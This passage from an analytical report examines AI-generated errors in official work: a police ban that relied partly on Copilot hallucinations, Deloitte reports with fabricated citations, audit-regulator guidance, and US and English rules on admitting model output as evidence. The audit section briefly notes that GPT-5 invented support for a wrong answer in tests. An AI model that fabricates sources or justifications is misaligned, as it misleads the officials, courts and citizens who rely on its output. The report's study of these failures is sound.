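Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence that supports what one already believes. All seven Amsterdam claims exaggerated the disorder, and most exaggerated the fans' part in it. The force consulted police in the Netherlands but apparently not in the other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It told the public and its own officers that the ban was about the fans' behaviour, and left out the danger to the fans themselves. According to the Home Affairs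 Committee, the police had high-confidence intelligence in September that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Neither inquiry found that antisemitism had motivated the police.

The order of events supports this explanation. The police had already told the safety group on 7 October that they preferred to have no away fans. An MP read out minutes recording that they gave this preference "in the absence of intelligence", although the officers replied that they had described the Dutch meeting orally. Cooke reviewed the recording and found the main briefing broadly accurate. On 9 October the chair asked for a clearer rationale. The police replied the next day in a letter containing several of the false claims about Amsterdam, some of which the Home Affairs Committee traced to an AI search.

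The group made its decision on 16 October, eight days before it received the West Ham sentence, so the invented match cannot have caused the ban. The other AI-derived claims may have contributed. The police did not repeat them in that day's briefing, but as Cooke noted, the commanders would have had them in mind. The ban would probably have happened without Copilot, because the police already preferred a ban and had real grounds for concern. Copilot seems to have supplied extra claims when the chair asked for a stronger justification, and officers who already believed the fans were unusually dangerous were not much inclined to doubt them.

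The safety group could have questioned the claims too, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The Home Affairs Committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a justification afterwards.

### The conduct investigation and new police guidance

Guildford stepped down in January 2026, as the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reports. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence by 26 August. The IOPC (2026) announced that day that it was investigating five people. It saw an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and was investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff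 member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigators had not yet decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

The IOPC describes the 24 October report as the basis for the ban, but this does not fit the inspectorate's chronology. The difference could matter to the officers who worked on the report, because a document that helped cause the ban is more serious than one used to defend it afterwards.

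The inspectorate published its final report in September. The report recommends that chief constables apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product made with AI, and that safety groups always have a person verify AI-generated material (Police Professional, 2026, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*). West Midlands Police has barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work. In October, forces across England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including the preparation of court statements (Thorne, 2026, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*).

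A rule requiring people to verify AI-generated material would have caught the West Ham match if the staff member had disclosed the Copilot search, but not the errors officers made without AI. A better rule for a document like this would require someone outside the planning team to check every factual claim against its source, whether or not AI was involved.

### Deloitte's review of a welfare penalty system

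The faulty document in Australia was an independent assurance review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to assess whether the framework worked as the law and the department's own policies required. The question was sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, known as robodebt, had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

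Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, read it after publication and found references to academic works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a colleague, a professor of public law, on a subject outside her field. The report also quoted a nonexistent passage from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a Federal Court case about robodebt, and misspelled the judge's name.

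Rudge found the errors because he knew the people and the subject. A reader from another field might have accepted a plausible title attributed to a real professor, as the department apparently did when it published the report.

The department published a corrected version in early October. Deloitte had removed the invented quotation and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. The new version also disclosed for the first time that the review team had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department held the licence and hosted the tools on its own systems. Deloitte did not publicly blame GPT-4o for the false references. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

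Deloitte Australia's chief executive wrote to the head of the department on 14 October. The letter, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), takes responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but mentions neither AI nor the refund. Its emphasis on review is reasonable, since anyone who opened the *Amato* judgment would have seen that the quotation was missing. But it does not explain how the quotation got into the draft, which the department would need to know to judge what else in the report might have come from the same source.

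### Whether Deloitte's findings still stood

Deloitte and the department maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing that nobody could trust recommendations based on a flawed method that the firm had not disclosed at first. He also noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

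A replacement reference can't have been the reason for the original claim, so a reader should not count it as evidence that the consultants had examined beforehand. The same problem applies to the fuller justification that the West Midlands officers wrote after making their recommendation. The original claim may still be true, since a consultant may know something from experience and find a citation for it later.

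How much the errors matter depends on the finding. If the reviewers found a defect by examining the software, an invented book about public law does not affect that finding. Claims about what the law requires are in more doubt, because the legal discussion relied partly on an invented judgment. Deloitte also said that the team had used GPT-4o-based tools to deal with gaps in the system's documentation and in traceability, the ability to connect each rule in the software to the requirement behind it. Traceability was one of the review's main subjects, and correcting the reference list does not show how accurate the model's work on it was.

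A convincing answer to Rudge would have listed the findings, the evidence for each, and which ones used the model's output. Someone could then have repeated a sample of that work without the model.

### False references in other government documents

False references have appeared in several other official documents, and it is often unclear whether a model produced them. The evidence that a model did so varies in strength across three examples from 2025.

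- **US children's health report:** in May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again commission, chaired by the health secretary, published a report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. Some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's tools add to citations, which is strong evidence that someone used those tools to find sources. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version, without confirming any use of AI.
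- **Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan:** this ten-year plan for the Canadian province's schools cited at least 15 sources that did not exist. One was a film that also appears in a university's style guide, as a made-up example of how to cite films. Its authors had not confirmed using AI when journalists reported the errors in September 2025.
- **Newfoundland and Labrador's health workforce plan:** the same province paid Deloitte's Canadian firm almost C$1.6 million for this report. After a local news outlet found false citations in November 2025, Deloitte said that it had used AI selectively to support a small number of research citations, but not to write the report. The firm stood by its recommendations.

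The reference to the film could have come from a model that reproduced the style guide's example from its training data, or from a person who copied the example by mistake. Either way, a non-existent source shows that nobody checked the reference properly.

In all three cases, journalists checked the documents after publication. They could do this because the documents were public and had reference lists. A confidential police briefing or an internal assessment may not be public or have a reference list.

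### What audit evidence has to be

Financial audits have more explicit rules about evidence. Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditing standards require the auditor to obtain sufficient evidence, meaning enough of it, and appropriate evidence, meaning that it is relevant and reliable. An auditor who needs fifty invoices to address a risk, for example, would not meet these requirements with ten, or with fifty from the wrong year.

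The most detailed official treatment of language models in audits is *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026 by the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. The guidance also covers agentic systems, in which a model plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. It allows auditors to rely on a model's output as evidence, but they must judge the amount and quality of evidence it provides, and its reliability is only part of that judgement. Auditors may need less confidence in output that only directs them to other evidence, such as a contract to examine.

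The guidance does not demand perfect accuracy. An audit is meant to bring audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong, down to an acceptably low level. A tool that sometimes fails may be acceptable if it lowers this risk by more than the alternatives do when it works. Suppose that the older procedure would miss a misstatement with probability t. A procedure that uses a model would miss it with probability a when the model's output is sound and b when it is deficient, and a fraction d of outputs are deficient. The new procedure is better if

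(1 − d) · a + d · b < t, which means d < (t − a) / (b − a)

As an illustration, if t is 10%, a is 4% and b is 40%, the firm could tolerate deficient outputs up to about 17% of the time. If auditors trust the tool so completely that b rises to 80%, the tolerable rate falls to about 8%. The accuracy the tool needs therefore depends heavily on how well auditors notice bad output, and someone has to measure that first.

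### How a model can weaken an audit

The FRC divides the risks into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology.

**Deficient output** means that the tool produces something wrong or incomplete. A model can cause this through five types of fault:

- hallucination, in the narrow sense of fabrication;
- omission;
- distortion of the meaning or emphasis of real information;
- faulty reasoning;
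- inconsistency, either within one output or with earlier ones.

The West Ham match was a hallucination. If a model turned a few incidents in Amsterdam into a campaign by hundreds of fans, that would be a distortion. Faults can also arise when several components pass information along, even if each one works as intended. The guidance gives the example of an agentic system that repeatedly compresses its original instruction to save space and ends up working towards a slightly different goal. People can also cause deficient output, for example by uploading last year's memo about a company that has since changed.

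**Misuse of output** happens when the output is sound but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the FRC's example, a tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises the clauses it finds. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts, and so never looks for other obligations the company should have recorded.

**Non-compliant methodology** means that the firm's own procedures do not meet auditing standards, even when the tool works and staff follow instructions. A model might assess all 20,000 transactions in a year, where an auditor would once have tested 60 by hand, but each of the model's assessments may be much less conclusive than a person's test. The guidance says there may be no formula for comparing the two, so the firm has to use professional judgement and avoid overstating what the new method proves.

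To reduce misuse, the guidance suggests that a tool explain its output, for example by showing its chain of thought and the information it considered. References to the source are the more useful part of the explanation, because a model can invent support for a wrong answer, as GPT-5 did in Verma's tests.

### A contract review, step by step

One of the FRC's two worked examples concerns revenue. Companies sometimes record income too early or record too much of it, particularly under complicated contracts. Auditors therefore test a sample of contracts, and the imaginary firm in the example uses a model to choose which ones:

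1. Software splits each contract into sections and gives each section a fixed identifier.
2. The model extracts passages that may indicate risk, such as bonuses, refunds and contingent payments, and cites the identifiers.
3. Some indicators count simply because they are present. Others need judgement, for instance on whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. The model evaluates these separately, with a different prompt for each indicator.
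4. A calculator, not the model, combines the indicators into a risk score.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold and can see which indicators raised its score.

Specialists write the prompts, and individual auditors are not allowed to write their own. The firm tests the tool centrally before release, using contracts from different industries and some deliberately ambiguous ones. The model also has to refer a passage to a person when it has low confidence in how to treat it.

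The auditor opens and tests the contracts that the model selects, so the model cannot invent their contents without anyone noticing. Omissions are more dangerous. If the model overlooks a refund clause, the contract may score too low to be selected, and nobody will read it as part of this procedure.

The threshold determines how much damage an omission does. Suppose that 60 contracts each contain three indicators of equal weight, and that the model finds each indicator 95% of the time, independently of the others. If a contract needs all three to reach the threshold, the chance of selecting it is

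0.95³ ≈ 0.86

and the tool would miss about nine of the 60. If two indicators are enough, the chance becomes

0.95³ + 3 · 0.95² · 0.05 ≈ 0.99

and it would probably miss none or one. The cost is that the auditor will also have to test more contracts that turn out to be harmless. The FRC makes the same point in words, and tells firms to set the threshold after considering how well the model performed in testing. In practice the errors may not be independent. A contract written in unusual language could hide all three indicators from the model at once, and then a lower threshold would help much less.

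The example does not require anyone to review the model's classification of each contract. Auditors check whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and watch for signs of trouble while they test the selected contracts. The guidance treats the tool's performance in central testing as a good proxy for its performance in use. That is only true if the company's contracts resemble the test contracts, and auditors who mostly see the selected contracts may not notice a mismatch.

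A firm could check this by having someone read a random sample of the contracts below the threshold. If 60 such contracts contained no overlooked risk, the firm could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the rest did. With 900 contracts below the threshold, about 45 could still contain an overlooked risk, so a small sample would reveal a badly failing tool but not a slightly faulty one.

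In the FRC's other, stricter example, a model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, much as the Home Office's tool summarises asylum interviews. Each point in the summary cites the section of the minutes it came from, a feature the Home Office's pilot lacked. The auditor must also read the minutes in full. This removes much of the possible time saving, but the summary can still help the auditor find the most important passages and themes that run through several meetings. The firm in the example considered building a more complex tool that might make the full reading unnecessary, but decided that current models were too uncertain to rely on in that way.

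### The US regulator and the largest firms

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of listed companies, which require auditors to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence. In 2024 it amended its standards on audits that use software to analyse electronic data, effective for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments cover matters such as whether the data are reliable and what auditors should do about items the software flags. They apply to technology-assisted analysis in general and do not set separate tests for language models. In a July 2024 paper, the board's staff reported that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administrative work and research, and that people remained responsible for the results.

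In practice, the two countries therefore differ in how detailed their advice is. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the British guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. American firms have to work out for themselves how the general rules apply to a model that omits or misstates a clause, while British firms have worked examples, although these leave most decisions to the firm's professional judgement. Neither regulator lets auditors shift responsibility to the tool.

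The FRC also says that it did not write the guidance in response to known faults in audit quality. This offers limited reassurance, because few people may have looked for such faults. When the Council reviewed the six largest British audit firms' use of automated tools in June 2025, it found that they were not formally monitoring how the tools affected audit quality. The firms tested tools before release and tracked how much staff used them, but a tool can pass its tests, become popular and still lead auditors to miss things. The new guidance recommends monitoring the quality of outputs and patterns of failure, which would give later reviews something to measure.

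## Deciding whether a model's output is admissible evidence

An auditor who doubts a model's output can give it less weight and look for better evidence, but in an American jury trial, the judge must first decide whether the jurors may see the output at all. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in federal courts and serve as a pattern for many states, were written with witnesses, documents and instruments in mind. A language model's output shares features with all three, so its admissibility depends largely on who presents it and what they want to prove.

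### A summary of 10,000 emails

Suppose a factory sues the company that sold it pumps. The factory has to prove that the seller's managers knew of a faulty seal before delivery in March. The seller has handed over 10,000 emails. A paralegal at the factory's law firm uploads them to a model and asks what the managers knew and when. The model writes a two-page summary, which includes the sentence "Managers knew of the seal defect by January." The firm wants the paralegal to present this summary to the jury, with no other witness to explain the model.

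The first test is relevance, which is easy to meet. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and a statement about what managers knew in January qualifies. The judge can still exclude the statement under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

The firm must then authenticate the summary, which means showing that it is what the firm says it is. The paralegal can testify that she uploaded the emails, typed the question and printed the reply. But for the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) suggests describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result", and she knows little about the model's accuracy. A lenient judge might accept her comparison of a few sentences with the emails as sufficient, because authentication only requires enough evidence for a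 reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Judge Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, presents a draft note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that calls this threshold "significantly lower" than the one for reliability.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. But Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a labelled pin on a Google Earth satellite image was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically. The court treated doubts about the pin's accuracy as a matter of authentication. On that reasoning,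 the model's sentence about the managers is not hearsay either.

The emails themselves can be hearsay because people wrote them. The factory can use emails from the seller's managers, since the rules do not treat an opposing party's statements as hearsay. It would need a hearsay exception for an email in which a customer's engineer claims the managers had known since January. If the model took the date from the engineer's email, its summary would present a customer's allegation as if it came from the managers' emails.

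Rule 1006 seems to fit the summary best. It lets a party prove the content of very long records with a summary if the records are themselves admissible and the other side can examine them. The person who prepared a summary can usually explain how they did it, but the paralegal can explain only how the emails were uploaded. Although the seller has the emails and can look for mistakes, its lawyers may have to search all 10,000 to disprove a sentence that has no references.

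### What an expert would have to show

A party that calls an expert must satisfy Rule 702. It has to show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* standard, after the 1993 Supreme Court decision that made federal judges responsible for screening expert evidence. The model's score on a general test would not satisfy the last requirement, which concerns these emails and this question.

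A data scientist could test part of the work by sampling. Suppose the model finds 400 emails that mention the defect, and a person reads them all and agrees. The person also reads a random 300 of the other 9,600 and finds no mention of it. With 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the 9,600, or 95 emails, mention the defect, so the model found at least

400 / (400 + 95) ≈ 81%

of the emails that matter. Lawyers have used similar checks for more than a decade, when software helps them pick out the documents they must give to the other side. But people then read the documents and draw the conclusions. The sample says nothing about whether the managers understood in January that they had a defective seal, which is an inference from the emails. For that, the expert would need to compare the model's inferences with those of careful readers on similar material.

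### How a party can avoid the expert test

Rule 702 applies to a witness who testifies as an expert, and the paralegal doesn't claim to be one. Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge. But she can reply that she has no opinion and is only reporting what she saw on her own screen.

Furman gives the example of a face-recognition match presented by someone who "merely pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries another example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

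A judge could still exclude such testimony by treating it as disguised expert opinion, demanding better proof of accuracy under Rule 901(b)(9) or finding it misleading under Rule 403. All of these depend heavily on the judge. National Law Review expects some courts to admit disputed AI evidence and others to exclude similar evidence, depending on how comfortable the judge is with the technology.

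### Rulings on experts who used models

The best-known rulings concern witnesses who vouched for their evidence. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York court that handles wills and trusts had to decide in October 2024 whether a trustee had cost a trust money by keeping a property in the Bahamas. An expert on damages had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot, but he could not remember what he had asked it or say which sources it had used.

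A New York judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. The judge found that the variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability, and he did not accept the damages figures of an expert who had used it. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can hold a *Frye* hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. New York uses the older *Frye* test instead of *Daubert*.

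The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, a smaller spread than in many accepted estimates of damages. But the question has fixed inputs and one correct answer, so at least two of the answers were wrong. The judge could not reproduce the expert's check because the expert had not kept the prompt.

*Kohls v. Ellison*, decided by a federal court in Minnesota in January 2025, concerned a state law against deepfakes in elections. The state's expert, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, used GPT-4o to help draft his sworn declaration. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. The judge accepted that the mistake was unintentional and did not object to using AI for research. But she excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one, because the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility.

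The court responded more mildly in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing the developer of Claude over song lyrics. A data scientist at Anthropic had submitted a declaration on how many of Claude's records the parties should sample. Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format one of her citations, and Claude gave the wrong title and authors for a real article. In May 2025, the judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the article and counted the error against the credibility of the whole declaration.

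The difference makes sense because Hancock had cited nonexistent articles under oath, on a subject close to his own expertise, while the article in *Concord* existed and readers could find it through the link. In both cases, the false citations resulted from how a person had prepared the evidence. *Weber* is the only one of these cases in which the court had to judge a model's answer as proof of a fact.

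In a Texas trial in September 2026, victims of a factory explosion were suing 3M. Their lawyers claimed that one of 3M's experts had produced more than 80% of his report with ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. One of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." A prompt like this specifies the conclusion, so the model's answer is not evidence that the conclusion is right. An expert may still use a model to write up a conclusion that he reached by sound methods.

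### Repeated runs and undisclosed prompts

The judge's experiment in *Weber* is easy to copy, but repeated runs can only show so much. Suppose a model estimates a sum of money. Its estimates have a constant error b, perhaps because it misreads a table every time, and they also vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n independent runs has an expected squared error of

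b² + σ²/n

Running a model more times reduces random error but not systematic error. If a model takes a sarcastic email literally, it may do so in every one of 100 runs, and the agreement would make the mistake look well supported. Some systems also let users change settings to make the answers vary less, without making them more accurate. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, though disagreement is a useful warning.

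Undisclosed runs are a more serious problem, since a party can submit only the answer it likes. Suppose the factory's lawyers ask the model whether the managers knew by January. The model outputs "yes" 90% of the time if they knew and 10% of the time if they did not. A single "yes" is then nine times as likely if the managers knew as if they did not, so it is fairly strong evidence.

Now suppose the lawyers ask 20 times, perhaps changing the wording, and print one "yes". If the runs are independent, they are almost certain to get at least one when the managers knew. When the managers did not know, the chance is still

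1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The printed "yes" is now only about 1.1 times as likely if the managers knew as if they didn't, so it is very weak evidence that they knew. The page looks the same in both cases. To assess it, the seller needs to know the prompt, the model version and how many attempts the firm made, including those it threw away.

American law does not always give the other side this information, because lawyers can usually keep their preparation for a case confidential and a prompt can reveal their strategy. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors suing OpenAI had quoted some of ChatGPT's answers in their complaint. The judge protected the prompts their lawyers had written for other tests, including tests whose results the authors had not used. This protection is reasonable while the answers only illustrate an allegation, but if a party later offers such an answer as proof, the other side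 needs to see the unused tests.

People who use a model without a lawyer's direction may have less protection against disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could see a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case, because Claude is not a lawyer and he had used it on his own initiative.

Ontario's draft rules on AI-generated evidence would require a party to disclose which system it used and what inputs it gave the system, but would leave disclosure of the prompts to the judge's discretion. In the pump case, the seller would automatically learn the name of the model and that the firm had uploaded the 10,000 emails, but it might have to ask the judge for the question the paralegal typed. This discretion protects lawyers' strategy, but a judge should normally order disclosure when the output is itself the evidence, because the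 other side needs the prompt to repeat the run and to see whether the wording was leading.

### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025 the federal advisory committee proposed a rule to close the gap for output presented without an expert. The vote was 8–1, with the Department of Justice against, according to the law firm Proskauer. The committee published the draft in August for public comment. The rule would require "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave the same evidence. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

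The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Furman reports that three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover faxes, emails and data copied from a phone. Others found the exception for simple instruments vague.

Some opponents feared that the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the wording would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable output. Parties could read a rule that lists what they must prove without an expert as an invitation to do without one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive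 Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the current rules, but the foundation was concerned with how lawyers would behave once a rule set out how to offer output without an expert.

Another objection was that Rule 702 was written for human experts. In testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness argued that judges should not have to adapt the rule's language to models and algorithms, and that the committee should write standards specifically for machines. The committee's adviser on drafting answered that experts often rely on AI themselves, so separate standards would subject the same output to two tests whenever an expert presented it.

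### The May 2026 redraft

On 7 May the committee considered three new versions and preferred the one that requires an expert in all but exceptional cases.

| | 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Output covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | The product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Sets out the four requirements in full |
| Proof of reliability | No particular kind | Ordinarily an expert, with other proof only in exceptional circumstances |
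| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Reasonable notice |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court can accept without proof |

The expert would explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output. The party could then show the output to the jury without calling the expert again. Jurors would not see anyone cross-examined about the output, so the draft note suggests that the judge warn them not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

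The note also lists factors for a judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. The pump summary would do badly on several of these. The supplier may replace the model before trial, making an exact repeat impossible, and the model may never have been tested on engineers' emails. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show, for instance through validation studies, that the system rarely makes mistakes. That exception would matter a great deal for language models, because even their developers can rarely explain why a model wrote one sentence rather than another.

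The redraft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute. The definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. A language model predicts words, but a reader would not normally call a summary of emails a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A court would probably still apply the rule to a language model because the note refers more generally to drawing inferences from data, but the wording could be disputed.

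A bigger problem is that both versions of the rule apply only if the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony. A paralegal who had read the emails herself could summarise them as an ordinary witness. Rule 707 might therefore not apply to the model's summary if it only reports who wrote what and when, even though the model could have invented an email or left one out. The rule would more clearly apply if the model estimated the chance that a manager was lying, or explained what a competent engineer would have understood. So the proposal deals better with machine opinions than with ordinary summaries, which are among the most common things people ask language models to write.

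### Whether courts need the rule yet

The simplest argument against Rule 707 is that existing rules are enough. Lexvisio (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the rules on experts can already handle sophisticated computer analysis. The legal news site Above the Law describes the rule as addressing "a problem that's not a problem", and notes that lawyers for both plaintiffs and companies objected at the first hearing. *Weber*, *Kohls* and *Concord* partly support this argument, because in each case the court dealt with the problem under existing law.

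In all of those cases, the other side could question a witness about their method, so the cases don't show what would happen with the paralegal. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in February 2026 as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

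The scarcity of published rulings on such output is weak evidence that parties rarely use it. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so no judge rules on whether the evidence is admissible. A defendant may also not know that a model produced a piece of evidence, or may not be able to afford an expert to challenge it.

Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited prosecutors' ability to have one forensic expert relay an absent analyst's statements. Prosecutors can usually call the analyst to testify instead, but they cannot call a model, and the Supreme Court has not decided how the right applies to a model's statements.

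Waiting to adopt a new rule has some advantages. A definition written in 2026 may fit the systems of 2030 badly, and hearings on reliability take time and money. These hearings can also require suppliers to reveal error rates and training data they would rather keep secret. In civil cases between companies that can afford experts, a few more years under the present rules would probably do little harm. The case for acting now is stronger in criminal trials, where a mistake can send someone to prison. A narrower rule that required prosecutors to give notice and call an expert would have answered much of the criticism that the proposed rule was too broad.

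The committee decided not to send the redraft out for another round of comment yet. Judge Dever, who chairs the judiciary's main rules committee, suggested hearing from technical experts and trial lawyers first, and the committee planned to do so in the autumn. It paired Rule 707 with a separate draft on deepfakes, which concerns whether a recording is genuine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect.

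LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the October symposium as a way to decide whether either draft was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because of the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI. Federal courts therefore still have no specific rule for the paralegal's summary.

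### Extending hearsay to machines

Bellin instead proposes changing the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. A witness generally cannot tell the jury what another person told her, and under this proposal she could not repeat what a model told her either, unless an exception applied. The party offering the pump summary would then have to justify admitting it, whether or not it resembled expert testimony. The proposal would therefore cover ordinary summaries, which Rule 707 might not.

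The committee had set hearsay aside because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts exclude hearsay mainly because nobody can cross-examine an absent person, so being unable to question a model seems to be a reason to extend the rule to it.

The hearsay exceptions are harder to adapt. Courts admit some statements because people tend to be truthful in certain situations, such as when they describe their symptoms to a doctor. A model has no comparable reason to be truthful, so most of these exceptions would make little sense for it. The business records exception could let in too much if a company's routine use of a model were enough to make the model's summaries admissible. Bellin considers the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to separating good AI evidence from bad. To use it that way, courts would probably need a new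 exception based on testing, which would raise many of the same questions as Rule 707.

Roth has long argued that none of the existing categories works well. According to *Machine Testimony*, courts variously treat machine output as hearsay, as a physical object or as a method behind an expert's opinion, and none of these gives jurors enough to assess whether the machine is credible.

### The English presumption about computers

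Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Parliament once required the party offering computer evidence in a criminal case to prove that the computer was working, but repealed that requirement in 1999. Courts went on to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The defendants often had no access to the information that would have exposed the faults.

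The presumption fits language models especially poorly. Unlike a broken thermometer, which no longer works as its maker intended, a language model can produce a fabricated statement while every part of the system works as designed. Proof that the system was working properly is therefore weak evidence that the statement is true.

Another rule of English criminal law, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, may be more useful. If the accuracy of a machine's statement of fact depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering the statement must prove that the information was accurate. For a model's summary of emails, that party would have to prove that the emails were accurate. But a summary that misstated accurate emails could still meet this requirement.

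In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) presents a December 2025 article that responds to the ministry's paper by applying the 2003 Act's hearsay rules to chatbots' opinions. Parliament had not changed the presumption by the end of 2025. A sensible replacement would require the party with access to the system to disclose known faults and error rates, since the other side usually cannot find them.

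### Government records drafted with a model

A court may admit a model's output more readily if an official has signed it. Under Rule 803(8), American courts admit many records of public offices despite the ban on hearsay, on the assumption that officials do their duty. In civil cases these include findings from an official investigation, and the Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that such findings can include opinions. A certified copy needs no witness to authenticate it. To keep the record out under this rule, the opponent has to show that it is untrustworthy.

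If the housing inspector's report came before a federal court in a civil case, her own observations of damp would probably be admissible under this exception. The tenant's belief that the leak followed the roof work would not be, because the tenant is not an official and had no duty to report it. But the model's draft dropped the words "Tenant in flat 4 thinks", so a judge who saw only the report could not tell that it included the tenant's statement, which needs its own exception.

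The opponent could challenge the report's trustworthiness by showing that a model drafted it and that nobody checked this sentence. But if the notes and the draft are not in the file, the opponent has little reason to ask whether a model drafted the report. Rule 707 might not help, because a court could treat a report that an official reviewed and signed as the official's own work. Bellin's approach would face the same difficulty. A consultant's report, such as Deloitte's review for the Australian government, would be less certain to qualify as a public record, because the agency did not make the findings itself.

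In a criminal trial, prosecutors cannot use this exception to put an officer's written observations before the jury in place of the officer's testimony. If the officer no longer remembers the incident, prosecutors may be able to use Rule 803(5) instead. It lets a witness read out a record that they made or adopted while their memory was fresh, if the record accurately reflects what they knew at the time. An officer who signed a draft from Axon's software could say that they had adopted it. The defence should then ask which sentences the officer checked against memory before signing, because an officer who only skimmed the draft cannot honestly say that it reflected what they knew.

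Many important decisions come before or after the trial. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to bail hearings, search warrants, grand juries or sentencing. A judge deciding whether to hold a suspect can therefore rely on the whole police report without first applying any of these tests.

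## Court decisions written with models

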